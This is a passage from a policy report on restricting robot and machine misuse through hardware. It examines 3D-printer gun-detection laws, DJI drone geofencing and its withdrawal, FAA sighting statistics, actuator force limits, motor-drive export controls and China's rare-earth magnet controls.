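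None of this applies yet. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, including safeguards against circumvention, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. The sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) starts a year after that, realistically in 2029. The ban exempts gunsmiths who hold both state and federal licences, once the attorney general approves the purchase. If the working group finds the technology unfeasible, the state need not write any rules until the group finds it feasible.

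California's law, AB 2047, enacted on 26 September 2026, has an even larger condition. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance, and the ban follows a year later. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. A standard published just before that deadline could therefore lead to a ban as late as mid-2032.

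An earlier draft was much closer to a firmware lock. It described a design in which the printer's firmware would check every set of printing instructions, and it made it a crime to disable the block with intent to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions. The enacted law restricts sales, so it would do little to stop an owner from changing the firmware after buying a compliant printer. Making the gun could still be a crime. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt. However, the sales ban as written seems to cover the resale of old printers.

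People disagree about whether any of this can work. A technical manager at Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told the Associated Press that the method is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites printing professionals who say nobody can build the technology.

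The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, gives the best technical reason to doubt that software can reliably detect gun parts. Software can detect banknotes because every genuine one carries the same design, but a gun part can take countless shapes because it only has to perform a simple mechanical function. A loose match will block lawful parts, and a strict one will miss altered guns. No public test yet shows how severe this trade-off is. Physna has a product to sell, and EFF also opposes the laws on other grounds, so the ASTM and New York reviews would be more useful if they published error rates.

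A 3D printer receives the complete shape of an object before it starts printing. The firmware in a robot's leg receives only a few joint positions and forces at a time, which don't show what the robot is being used for. If gun detection proves unreliable in printers, a check for misuse in motor firmware is unlikely to work.

### The case against locking out the owner

A firmware lock that enforces one rule can also prevent many lawful uses. EFF raised this objection to the earlier California draft. It argued that owners and independent workshops could not install alternative firmware, which some need for repairs or unusual work. A manufacturer could use the lock to force customers to buy its own parts and materials. New competitors would have to pay for a blocking system and state approval. If a manufacturer stopped updating its block, its old printers could become illegal to resell. Security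 researchers would risk prosecution for studying how the lock works.

The last objection became much weaker when California dropped the proposed criminal offense, but the others apply to any robot with signed firmware. A robot may well still be useful after its maker closes. If nobody else has the signing key, the owner can't install corrected firmware, however serious the flaw.

Manufacturers reply that access for repair is also access for tampering. Schaeffer (2023), who heads a trade group for diesel manufacturers, asked Maryland legislators considering a right-to-repair bill to put the EPA's tampering report on the record. The report only partly supports this argument. Half of the removals of emissions controls happened by the time the truck was three years old, which suggests that many buyers wanted lower running costs or more power rather than a repair. But the report doesn't show that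 giving repairers more information would increase tampering, and the more than half a million removals it records happened without such a law.

Legislators can also allow repairs without allowing people to remove the lock. In February 2026 the EPA issued guidance that the Clean Air Act allows farmers to override emissions controls temporarily while they repair equipment. New York, which ordered the printer lock, also has a law on sharing diagnostic and repair information for digital equipment. A similar rule for robots could require makers to authorise replacement parts and to give independent workshops the tools to install signed firmware, without giving them the signing key.

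There are also partial solutions for machines whose makers stop supporting them. The Cyber Resilience Act generally requires at least five years of security updates, and a law could require makers to leave their signing keys with a trustee in case they close. Another option is to let owners install their own key, after which the robot displays and records that it no longer runs the maker's software. This still prevents strangers from installing software and addresses most of the repair objections, but the lock can no longer enforce restrictions on the owner.

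A maker that does want to restrict the owner can limit the drawbacks by locking as little as possible. To limit joint speed or force, it could sign one small piece of motor firmware and leave the rest of the robot open. But enforcing a rule about weapons involves the cameras, the model that interprets their images, and the planner, so the lock would have to cover nearly all the software that customers and integrators want to change.

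## Drone geofencing from 2013 to 2026

Enforcing a rule about where a drone may fly takes much less software than enforcing a rule about weapons, because the drone's position can be checked against a map without information about its owner's intent. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, began geofencing its drones in 2013. The system could warn pilots or block their flights, and it became the longest public test of a misuse restriction in a mass-market robot. DJI stopped blocking flights in parts of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025.

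### How a drone checked the map

A DJI drone works out its position from satellite signals. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, explains that the geofencing system compared this position with a map of no-fly zones. When the drone was in or near one of these zones, the system warned the pilot through the app and blocked the drone from entering the restricted airspace.

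For a circular zone, the check is a distance calculation. Suppose the zone has a radius of 1,200 metres, and the drone is 600 metres east and 800 metres north of the centre. The distance is √(600² + 800²) = 1,000 metres, so the drone is inside the zone and won't take off.

Geofences around airports had a more complicated shape. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes it from a 2017 DJI manual. Drones could not fly at all inside an inner circle. Beyond it, they could fly below a ceiling that began at 20 metres and rose at an angle of 15 degrees, out to a distance of a mile. At 300 metres beyond the circle, the ceiling would have been 20 + 300 × tan 15°, or about 100 metres. A drone could therefore film a garden near an airport but not climb into the path of a landing plane.

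DJI graded its zones by how hard they were to override.

| Zone | What the app did | How the pilot could fly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Showed a message | Carry on |
| Enhanced warning | Showed a message and held the drone back | Override the limit in the app |
| Authorisation | Showed a message and held the drone back | Override the limit with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Showed a message and prevented flight | Ask DJI to unlock the zone |

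A drone's firmware has nearly all the evidence needed to enforce this rule, because a drone in front of an airliner is dangerous whatever its pilot intends. But the firmware can't detect whether a pilot has a good reason to enter a restricted zone, such as inspecting an airline's parked aircraft, so DJI needed a way to unlock zones. The method also depends on satellite reception, so a walking robot inside a warehouse would need another way to locate itself.

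### How the system grew

DJI describes the first version of its geofencing as a voluntary safety feature from a time when consumer drones were new and there were few formal rules. It was meant to stop pilots from accidentally entering the airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. In this report's terms, DJI aimed it at careless users.

Political pressure grew in the summer of 2015, when drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced legislation to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. That November, DJI announced a more flexible system that added live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums, and let people with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. Leswing reports that pilots verified their accounts with a phone number and a credit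 card, which gave DJI a way to trace anyone who unlocked a zone.

DJI had a commercial reason to allow exceptions to its geofencing. Its hardware featured in 71% of US government approvals for commercial drone use, and many of the approved operators had lawful work in sensitive places. A block without exceptions would have pushed them towards other makers.

Schumer's legislation stalled, so the system remained voluntary. A lawyer quoted by Leswing saw DJI's update as an example of the industry responding to regulators' concerns, perhaps in the hope of holding off "draconian legislation". If that was part of DJI's motive, the company would have less reason to maintain the system once legislators turned to other kinds of rules.

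### What drone detectors recorded in Florida

The best evidence on how pilots responded comes from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. In May 2018, its researchers ran an AeroScope for 13 days on top of a three-storey building in Daytona Beach. The AeroScope is a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller, including the drone's position. *Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues) compared the drones' positions with those of crewed aircraft and with DJI's geofencing zones.

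The receiver recorded 192 flights, 190 of them with a location. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that all 190 were inside some kind of geofencing zone. More than 85% were in the lower-level warning zones, 7.4% (about 14 flights) were in authorisation zones, and 6.3% (about 12 flights) were in restricted zones.

AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the zones were "relatively ineffective" at preventing or deterring flights "unless they impose operational restrictions". The researchers recommended that manufacturers match their zones to the altitude limits on maps from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and require an unlock code for flights that need permission. DJI announced that it would refine its airport zones from that November.

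The same group had run a similar study in Tampa a few months earlier, with 258 usable detections over 19 days. None of the detections was in a restricted zone, two were in authorisation zones, and half were in enhanced warning zones, where the pilot had to dismiss a message before flying. Wallace and colleagues also concluded from that study that geofencing worked only if it restricted the flight in some way.

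This reading is reasonable, but the data support it less firmly than the wording suggests, because an AeroScope can't detect a flight that never took off. Suppose 40 people in Daytona Beach wanted to fly in restricted zones during those 13 days, and 12 of them did. The block would have stopped 70% of them. If instead only 12 people wanted to fly there and all obtained unlock codes, the block would have stopped nobody, but the receiver would have recorded the same 12 flights.

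The share of flights in each kind of zone also depends on how much of the area that kind of zone covered. Every located flight in Daytona Beach was in a zone of some sort, so there were no flights outside the zones for comparison. The 85% figure is evidence that many people flew despite a warning, but it doesn't count those who read the warning and decided not to fly.

A flight in a restricted zone didn't necessarily mean that geofencing had failed, since DJI could unlock those zones for people with permission, and flights in warning zones weren't necessarily illegal. The receiver detected only DJI drones, which made up an estimated 72% of the market. The researchers also cautioned that many of the Daytona Beach results wouldn't generalise, because the city has a racetrack and waterways that attract drone pilots.

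The evidence against warnings is stronger than the evidence for blocks. In Tampa, at least 129 drone detections involved pilots who had seen an enhanced warning and flown anyway. The evidence for blocks comes from small, differing counts in two cities, one with 12 flights in restricted zones and the other with none.

### Why DJI stopped blocking flights

In January 2024, DJI began replacing its own zones with official maps in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. On 13 January 2025, DJI's apps in the US switched to showing the FAA's data, and the old restricted zones became enhanced warning zones. The app alerts the pilot, who decides whether to fly.

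DJI's main argument was that regulators had caught up. The FAA and its European counterparts now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules. Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position and its operator's location, makes offenders easier to find. DJI said the change put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear final legal responsibility for a flight. Another DJI article was titled "DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool". That describes the warnings well, but restricted zones did more than educate, because drones wouldn't fly inside them.

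DJI had a fair case for removing the blocks. A private company had been deciding who could use airspace, with a map that didn't always match the official one, and people with FAA permission still had to ask DJI. But safety researchers had already found that pilots tend to fly through warnings, and DJI replaced its strictest zones with the kind that pilots had ignored in half of the Tampa detections. In *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, a 2025 study for the FAA, Wallace, Rice and colleagues predicted that removing the blocks would lead to more flights near airports and over prisons and other protected sites. They couldn't test this because their measurements ended before the US change.

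Some people suspected a political motive. Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after a notice from the US Department of Commerce that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied that the change was retaliation and said it had long planned it. The withdrawal in Europe had begun a year earlier, which supports DJI's account but doesn't settle why the US change came when it did.

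The change also came in the same week as a well-publicised accident, in which a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Malibu during the Los Angeles fires and left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its wing. Moore dates the collision to 8 January, while Avitt (2026), in the US Forest Service's *Busy airspace*, gives 9 January. DJI had not yet withdrawn its US blocks on either date, so the withdrawal can't have caused the collision. Avitt writes that the drone was violating a temporary flight restriction, but Moore found that the aircraft's path seemed to have stayed outside the restricted area. If so, a working geofence might not have stopped the drone.

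DJI removed the restriction itself through an update, which pilots installed by connecting the app to the internet and pressing a button. In 2015 the company had used a mandatory update to make the system more sophisticated. A maker that can add a restriction to robots it has already sold can usually remove one the same way, and no US law required DJI to keep this one.

### Airport sightings before and after

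Nobody seems to have published a count of DJI flights in the formerly blocked zones before and after January 2025, which would directly test the effect of the withdrawal. Commentators mostly rely on drone sightings near airports reported to the FAA by pilots, members of the public and the police. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* lists these reports in quarterly files going back to late 2019.

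Two press counts of those records cover the period around the withdrawal. The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* gives counts for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) gives the later figures.

| Quarter | DJI's US blocks | Reported sightings |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | In force | 327 |
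| January–March 2025 | Withdrawn from 13 January | 411 |
| April–June 2025 | Withdrawn | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | Withdrawn | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | Withdrawn | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | Withdrawn | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | Withdrawn | 601 |

The totals in ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) closely match these counts. ABC7 New York reports 1,674 sightings for 2024, 1,859 for 2025 (the four quarters add up to 1,864), and 919 for the first half of 2026 (compared with 921).

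Sightings rose by about 26% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, which might suggest that the withdrawal had an immediate effect. In the first quarter of 2026, with the blocks still off, they fell to 320, slightly below the level before the withdrawal. Second-quarter sightings also fell slightly, from 617 to 601. If removing the blocks caused a lasting increase, something else must have offset it in 2026.

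Seasonal changes in sightings are much larger than any of these annual changes. *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026) presents the rise from 320 to 601 sightings as a sign of a national security crisis, but people fly more drones in warm weather, and sightings had also risen by half between the first two quarters of 2025. Comparing the same quarter in different years removes the seasonal effect, but only the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 allow such a comparison across the withdrawal.

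That comparison is also imperfect, because sightings could have risen in early 2025 even if the number of drones had stayed the same. In late 2024, reports of "mystery drones" over New Jersey became national news, and the authorities later said that many of the aircraft had been flying with the FAA's permission. After weeks of such coverage, pilots and the public were probably more likely to notice a light in the sky and report it as a drone.

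Other changes could have pushed the 2026 figures down. FAA (2026) announced that its policy now required legal action when a drone flight endangered the public or violated airspace restrictions, with fines of up to $75,000 per violation. A December 2025 law gave state and local police new powers to act against threatening drones, according to a later update to the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2024). The US listing of foreign drones may also have affected which models people bought. But airports were on heightened alert in June 2026 because of the football World Cup, which could have increased the number of reports.

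The sightings are also an unreliable count of drones. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot approaching Kennedy Airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. Three days earlier, a United Airlines crew had reported a drone near Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of one. Either report could have been an honest mistake, since a pilot who passes a small object at several hundred kilometres an hour has little time to identify it.

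Many of the reported heights suggest that DJI's blocks would have made no difference. One report near Newark described a drone at 16,000 feet. According to Wallace and colleagues' Tampa study, DJI's software in 2018 kept its drones below 1,640 feet everywhere, a limit separate from the zones. If that limit still applied, an ordinary DJI drone couldn't have been at 3,000 feet either. On a standard 3-degree approach, the JetBlue plane at 3,000 feet would also have been about 17 kilometres from the runway, far outside the mile-wide ring in DJI's 2017 manual.

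A doubling of DJI flights in the zones the company used to block would be a serious deterioration near runways, but it could be hard to see in the FAA's total sightings. For example, if such flights caused 5% of sightings before the withdrawal, doubling them would raise the total by 5%, or about 16 in a quarter that starts at 327. The actual first-quarter total changed by more than 80 from one year to the next.

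Wallace and colleagues cite 1,762 sighting reports for 2016, close to the total for 2025. DJI's blocks were in force in 2016, and Americans owned far fewer drones then. Blocking by the largest manufacturer didn't keep sightings low, though they might have been higher without it.

Collisions would be a more meaningful measure, but they are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly. The FAA told ABC7 New York that there were at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions between drones and other aircraft from 2017 to April 2026, or about 1.8 a year. If collisions happen independently at that rate, a year with four or more would occur by chance about once every nine years, so it would take several years of high counts to show that the risk had doubled.

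Researchers could run a better test in Europe, because DJI removed its blocks there country by country. They could compare flights near airports in France and Germany, where DJI removed the blocks in January 2024, with flights near airports in countries that kept them until 2025. Both groups would have the same seasons and much of the same news, so if flights in the old restricted zones rose in France but not in countries that still had the blocks, the removal would be the likely cause. Drone detectors would provide better data than pilots' reports because they record the drone's model and exact position.

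### Drones that never checked DJI's map

DJI's geofences affected only people who flew its drones with its software. During Russia's war in Ukraine, modified firmware removed DJI's limits from about 200,000 drones, according to the firmware's developers.

People can also avoid the restriction by building their own drones. Drones built from generic motors, frames and circuit boards, with open-source flight software, never had DJI's limits. If the software includes a geofence, the owner draws the boundary and can delete it. General Aviation News (2018) reported the Embry-Riddle researchers' concern that not all drones used geofencing. Among manufacturers, DJI's rival 3D Robotics had introduced its own version in 2015, but Hexo, a smaller company, had supported the idea without fully implementing it.

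These gaps matter most for determined individuals and organised groups. Avitt writes that the pilots who flew over the Los Angeles fires were often "criminal, careless or clueless", and a block on an ordinary consumer drone would mainly stop the careless and the clueless. That could still help a lot, because a fire crew that sees an unauthorised drone has to suspend flights whatever the pilot's motives, sometimes for up to 15 minutes. The Forest Service counted 184 drone incursions during the two largest Los Angeles fires. Some happened while DJI's blocks were still in force, but the service doesn't report how many, or which makes were involved.

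### Remote ID

DJI cited Remote ID as one reason it no longer needed to block flights. A geofence can prevent a flight, while Remote ID helps the police find the pilot during the flight or afterwards. Remote ID deters people only if they expect someone to receive the signal and act on it.

In the United States, that expectation is often unrealistic. Wallace, Rice and colleagues found that receivers could detect the Remote ID signal from no more than about 10 miles away, and that the country had no single network of receivers. FAA figures from April 2025 showed Remote ID on 50% of registrations for commercial and other non-recreational flying, but on only 31% of recreational ones. A pilot who wants to stay anonymous can also choose a drone that doesn't transmit the signal.

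Most flights in the study lasted less than five minutes, so they are usually over before anyone can respond. An officer driving at 60 km/h covers only 5 kilometres in that time, and the pilot may have left before the officer arrives. The police could still trace the owner later if they had recorded the drone's serial number and the owner had registered it correctly.

The police also have to work out whether the flight was allowed. Wallace, Rice and colleagues tried to match the flights they detected in controlled airspace to approvals in the FAA's automated system. They could match 53% near Daytona Beach and only 32% near Terre Haute, Indiana. The others may still have been legal, because pilots can get permission in other ways that the system doesn't record.

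In July 2024, during a VIP's visit to Indianapolis, the researchers' receivers detected two DJI drones inside a temporary no-fly area. One hovered with a clear view of the protected site, and the researchers suspected that the police were flying it. They couldn't explain the other, which had a poor view of the site. They knew both models and where the pilots were standing, but still couldn't establish whether either flight was a violation. DJI's blocks were in force in the United States at the time, so either the pilots had unlocked the area or the block didn't cover it.

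Identification can work well when authorities assign enough people to it. After the collision in Los Angeles, the FBI and the county sheriff's department set up a team that detected drones as soon as they were switched on, located the pilots and sent officers to meet them. The team made 49 detections and interceptions in a single day, but few places could staff such an effort every day. Nationwide, the FAA announced fines for 18 drone operations that took place between 2023 and 2025. It has more than 3,500 reported sightings on file for 2024 and 2025 alone, though many were probably mistaken or impossible to trace.

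### Registration before the first flight in China

China has moved the identity check to when an owner first switches on a new drone. Under its mandatory national standard GB 46761-2025, effective 1 May 2026, a drone must not fly until its owner has registered it under their real name and activated it.

Like a geofence, activation can stop a drone from taking off, and like Remote ID, it links the drone to a person. It works without a nearby receiver, and careless buyers can't skip it as they could a voluntary form. Buyers who have given their real names may also think harder before flying over an airport.

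Registration does not limit where a drone goes after activation. A person could register honestly and then break the rules, or pay someone else to register the drone, as Russian units did with Starlink terminals. A drone built from generic parts has no manufacturer to withhold activation, so the authorities would have to find it by other means.

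## Actuators and motor drives

Even a drone built from generic parts needs motors and drives. A drive can keep a motor below a fixed limit, and a company that makes a scarce part can refuse to sell it. Governments and manufacturers have tried both on a large scale, though seldom to prevent robot misuse.

### What a joint can measure and limit

Most robot actuators contain an encoder, a sensor that reads the joint's angle. The drive calculates speed from the change in angle, and it measures the current flowing to the motor. In the motors that robots commonly use, torque is roughly proportional to current, so the drive can estimate force without a separate sensor:

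joint torque ≈ current × torque constant × gear ratio

With a motor current of 5 amps, a torque constant of 0.1 newton-metres per amp and a gear ratio of 100, a joint produces about 50 newton-metres of torque, ignoring friction. At the end of a half-metre arm, that torque gives a push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg bag. Capping the current at 2.5 amps would halve that force.

Makers of robot arms base many limits on these few measurements. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists caps on joint angle, speed, force, power and momentum. The person who sets up the arm can also define planes it may not cross and directions in which its tool may not point. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety system triggers a "Stop Category 0", the term in engineering standards for cutting power to the motors immediately.

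Some position limits slow the arm before it reaches them. An arm that brakes with a constant deceleration *a* can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is no more than √(2*ad*). If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and is 10 cm from a boundary, it can move at up to 1 metre per second. At 2.5 cm, it has to slow to 0.5 metres per second.

### What the standards require, and who sets the numbers

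ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition makes several of these limits compulsory. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an installed robot must have an emergency stop, a protective stop that works with devices such as light curtains, and a reduced-speed setting of at most 250 millimetres per second. The standard also limits the force and pressure of contact where an arm may touch people. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the part that covers the robot itself, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. In September 2026 the EU recognised the new edition, so manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

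ISO's *Robotics* (2025) applies to workplaces that exclude the public. Its exclusions include law enforcement, military and consumer robots. A separate standard for legged factory robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Legged robots need their own standard partly because cutting the power, which usually stops an arm safely, can make a balancing robot fall over.

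The maker supplies these functions but doesn't choose most of the settings. Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* gives that job to the integrator, who has to assess the whole installation before anyone switches it on. It says the user can also be the integrator, and Nelson Shea notes that many customers buy equipment and put it together themselves. Universal Robots tells integrators to always protect the settings with a password, because "purposeful or inadvertent changes" could injure or kill someone.

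The password on the speed limit stops a worker from raising it to finish a shift early. It doesn't restrict an owner who integrates the robot themselves, because they chose the password. To restrict the owner too, the maker would have to add a fixed limit that the adjustable ones can't exceed and protect it with signed firmware.

### The same motion with different results

Even a cap that nobody could change would not separate harmful uses from harmless ones that require the same motion. Suppose a robot closes a valve with a quarter-turn, at 30 degrees per second and with a torque of 5 newton-metres. The valve might feed a garden hose or the oxygen supply of a hospital ward. Closing the oxygen valve could kill someone, but a cap that prevented this motion would also prevent the robot from turning off the hose.

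A speed cap is much better at limiting how badly a robot can hurt someone by hitting them. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½ × mass × speed², so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 0.3 joules at 250 millimetres per second. That reduction helps the person who is hit, whether the blow is accidental or deliberate.

Universal Robots' safety system helps less if the arm is holding something sharp, hot or poisonous, because it doesn't monitor the tool on the end of the arm. The company tells integrators to add other safeguards when the tool is dangerous. Similarly, ISO says in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) that only a complete application, not a robot on its own, can be validated as suitable for working alongside people.

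A maker cannot set force caps low enough to make every robot harmless. A care robot needs nearly 700 newtons to lift a 70 kg patient, which is easily enough to injure someone. Lower caps suit robots with light jobs, such as sorting parcels or folding laundry.

### A legal limit inside a motor drive

In one case, a legal limit has been part of ordinary motor drives for more than a decade. It concerns the frequency of the alternating current that a drive sends to a motor, because the frequency determines how fast the motor turns:

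speed in revolutions per minute = 60 × frequency ÷ number of pole pairs

A pole pair is one north and one south magnetic pole in the motor. *ECCN 3A225 Limitations for Induction Motors*, from the drive maker Kollmorgen, gives the example of a motor with six pole pairs, which turns at 5,990 revolutions per minute when the frequency is 599 hertz (Hz).

Drives that run at 600 Hz or more have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, revised its entry on these drives in 2012. The United States adopted the change in August 2014 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), and the EU's version took effect that December.

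The EU's list covers a drive only if it meets three conditions: a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of at least 600 Hz, and frequency control more precise than 0.2%. In practice, coverage often depends on the operating frequency. The German manufacturer KEB, for example, says in *Authorisation requirement according to goods list item 3A225* (2022) that all its drives meet the other two conditions.

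Under the American rule, exporters must consider software limits as well as hardware when deciding whether a drive reaches the threshold. A drive whose electronics could run faster can therefore stay outside the control if its firmware limits it to 599 Hz. Because customers could otherwise download software to remove that limit, the same rule created a separate control on software and encryption keys specially designed to release a drive's performance.

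The EU list in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) exempts a limited drive only if removing the limit requires returning the drive to the original manufacturer or using software or a key that the list also controls. The limited drive can then be exported without a licence, but the software or key that unlocks it can't.

Manufacturers soon redesigned their products to stay below the threshold. In *Dual Use Changes* (2014), Kollmorgen announced that drives shipped after 15 December 2014 would be limited to 599 Hz and would not run its older firmware. Lenze gave the limited version of one drive a separate firmware series. According to Lenze's *Dual-use regulation*, customers can load only firmware from their drive's series.

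Drives respond differently when someone requests a speed above the limit. Kollmorgen's drive lowers the setting to the highest permitted value, shows a warning and keeps running. KEB's drive reports an error and switches off its output. Stopping may be safer when there is a fault, but a sudden stop can ruin whatever the machine is making.

### What lawful users lost, and why makers agreed

Some lawful work needs the higher frequencies. *High-frequency drive users* (2015), a trade article, mentions automotive testing, turbine test benches and grinding. Limits could greatly reduce a drive's maximum frequency, and Lenze's *Motor control* records a cut from 1,999 Hz to 599 Hz for one of the company's drives. But Lenze still supplied the faster version to customers who met certain conditions, and Kollmorgen kept an unlimited version for those who needed it. Control Techniques, a British manufacturer,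 limited most of its drives to 550 Hz and developed a separate high-frequency range.

The main loss for these customers was convenience, because they had to order a special product and needed a licence to export it or, in many cases, a machine that contained it. Collins (2016) points out in *FAQ* that the rule covers machine builders and integrators as well as drive makers, and that breaches can lead to fines or prison.

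Most customers did not need 600 Hz. Collins gives 400 Hz or higher as a common figure for the spindle of a computer-controlled machine tool, and Kollmorgen expected the change to leave most of its customers unaffected. The makers therefore gave up a little performance and spared themselves, and the machine builders who bought from them, a lot of paperwork.

Drive makers have a commercial reason to keep their 599 Hz limit, whereas DJI had no comparable reason to keep blocking flights. A drive maker that removed the limit would need export licences for its ordinary products again, and would probably lose sales to competitors that had kept it.

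### How well the limit has held

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these limits, or an estimate, like the EPA's for diesel pickups, of how many owners have removed them. The lack of reports is weak evidence of whether the limits hold, because an owner who removed one unlawfully would have little reason to report it.

The makers' documents show that they have kept the arrangement. KEB said in 2022 that users can't change its limit. Beckhoff's *Dual Use* still divides drives at 599 and 600 Hz under the EU's 2021 regulation, and the company's product codes identify the controlled version. Lenze's *EC dual-use regulation* says that quotations, orders and delivery papers carry a notice when a drive needs a licence, so a customs officer can see which version the papers describe without testing the drive.

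A government could offer robot makers a similar bargain, with easier exports for robots whose speed or force stays below a threshold. This would work only if misuse required exceeding the threshold and ordinary use rarely did. The frequency limit on motor drives comes close to meeting that condition. It is hard to think of an equivalent for armed robots, since carrying and aiming a rifle takes no unusual speed or force.

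### Parts with few makers

A robot needs parts that most workshops can't make, which gives the suppliers of those parts some power over who can build robots. Strong permanent magnets, usually made with rare-earth metals, let a small motor produce a lot of torque. Precision gears turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement without noticeable play. Some humanoids use roller screws in their limbs to turn rotation into straight-line motion.

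Magnets have the most clearly concentrated supply. *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026) puts China's share of world magnet production above 90%. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) gives a similar figure for its share of rare-earth refining, the step before magnet-making. Mark's figure of up to 4.5 kg of magnets per humanoid is less certain because the article promotes a company trying to build a supply chain outside China. The estimate of about 30 motors per robot in *China's Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (China Money Network, 2026) also comes from an article promoting such a company.

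Reliable public figures on market share for precision gears and roller screws are hard to find. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco are long-established gear suppliers, but that doesn't show how much of today's market either controls. Anyone who wants to base a restriction on these parts would first have to find out how quickly other manufacturers could replace a supplier that refused to sell.

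### China's magnet controls

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

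Musk's account is good evidence that the licences caused trouble for one prominent company, but there is little public evidence from other robot makers. The controls did not cause a lasting worldwide shortage of Chinese magnets. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, with supplies flowing freely to most of the world. But China was holding back shipments to the United States and had restricted those to Japan since January.

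China has since announced further controls and paused some of them. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) gives the dates of the rare-earth pause. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) covers older measures aimed at the United States. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) covers the newest controls, which apply to robots and their joints.

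| Announced | What the control covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dual-use goods for US military users or military uses | In force |
| 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with a licence for each case |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some related technology, and some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
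| November 2026 | Integrated robot joints, robot hands, large legged robots and related software | Starts on 29 December 2026 |

The pause therefore leaves the licensing that affected Tesla in place. The new control on joints could matter more to some robot makers, because a company that buys integrated joints ready-made may not know how to build its own. Each joint combines the motor, gearing and electronics in one unit. AIAIAI.FYI's *China requires export licenses for legged robots, robot hands and joints* (2026) reports that the Chinese government says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. It is unknown how strictly the government will apply them.

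### Can scarcity enforce a rule about use?

A supplier can restrict how a product is used as a condition of sale. China did this with its ban on dual-use exports for American military purposes, and the assurance Musk described would have done the same for magnets. The buyer names the user and the purpose, and the government refuses the licence if it objects to either.

After delivery, the supplier has much less control. A magnet doesn't record where it is or what it moves, and it works just as well in an armed robot as in a warehouse robot. The supplier has to rely on inspections, tips and the buyer's fear of losing the next shipment.

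That fear depends on how many magnets the buyer needs. A humanoid needs up to 4.5 kg of magnets, so a company that builds 100,000 a year needs up to 450 tonnes and can't easily hide its purchases or do without its main supplier. Someone who wants ten robots needs 45 kg at most. If they buy finished robots or already own them, a control on magnets doesn't affect them. The new licences for whole robots would also miss many small ones, because the weight threshold is 65 to 80 kg. The Unitree Go2, which a blogger identified in the footage from Haiti, weighs about 15 kg.

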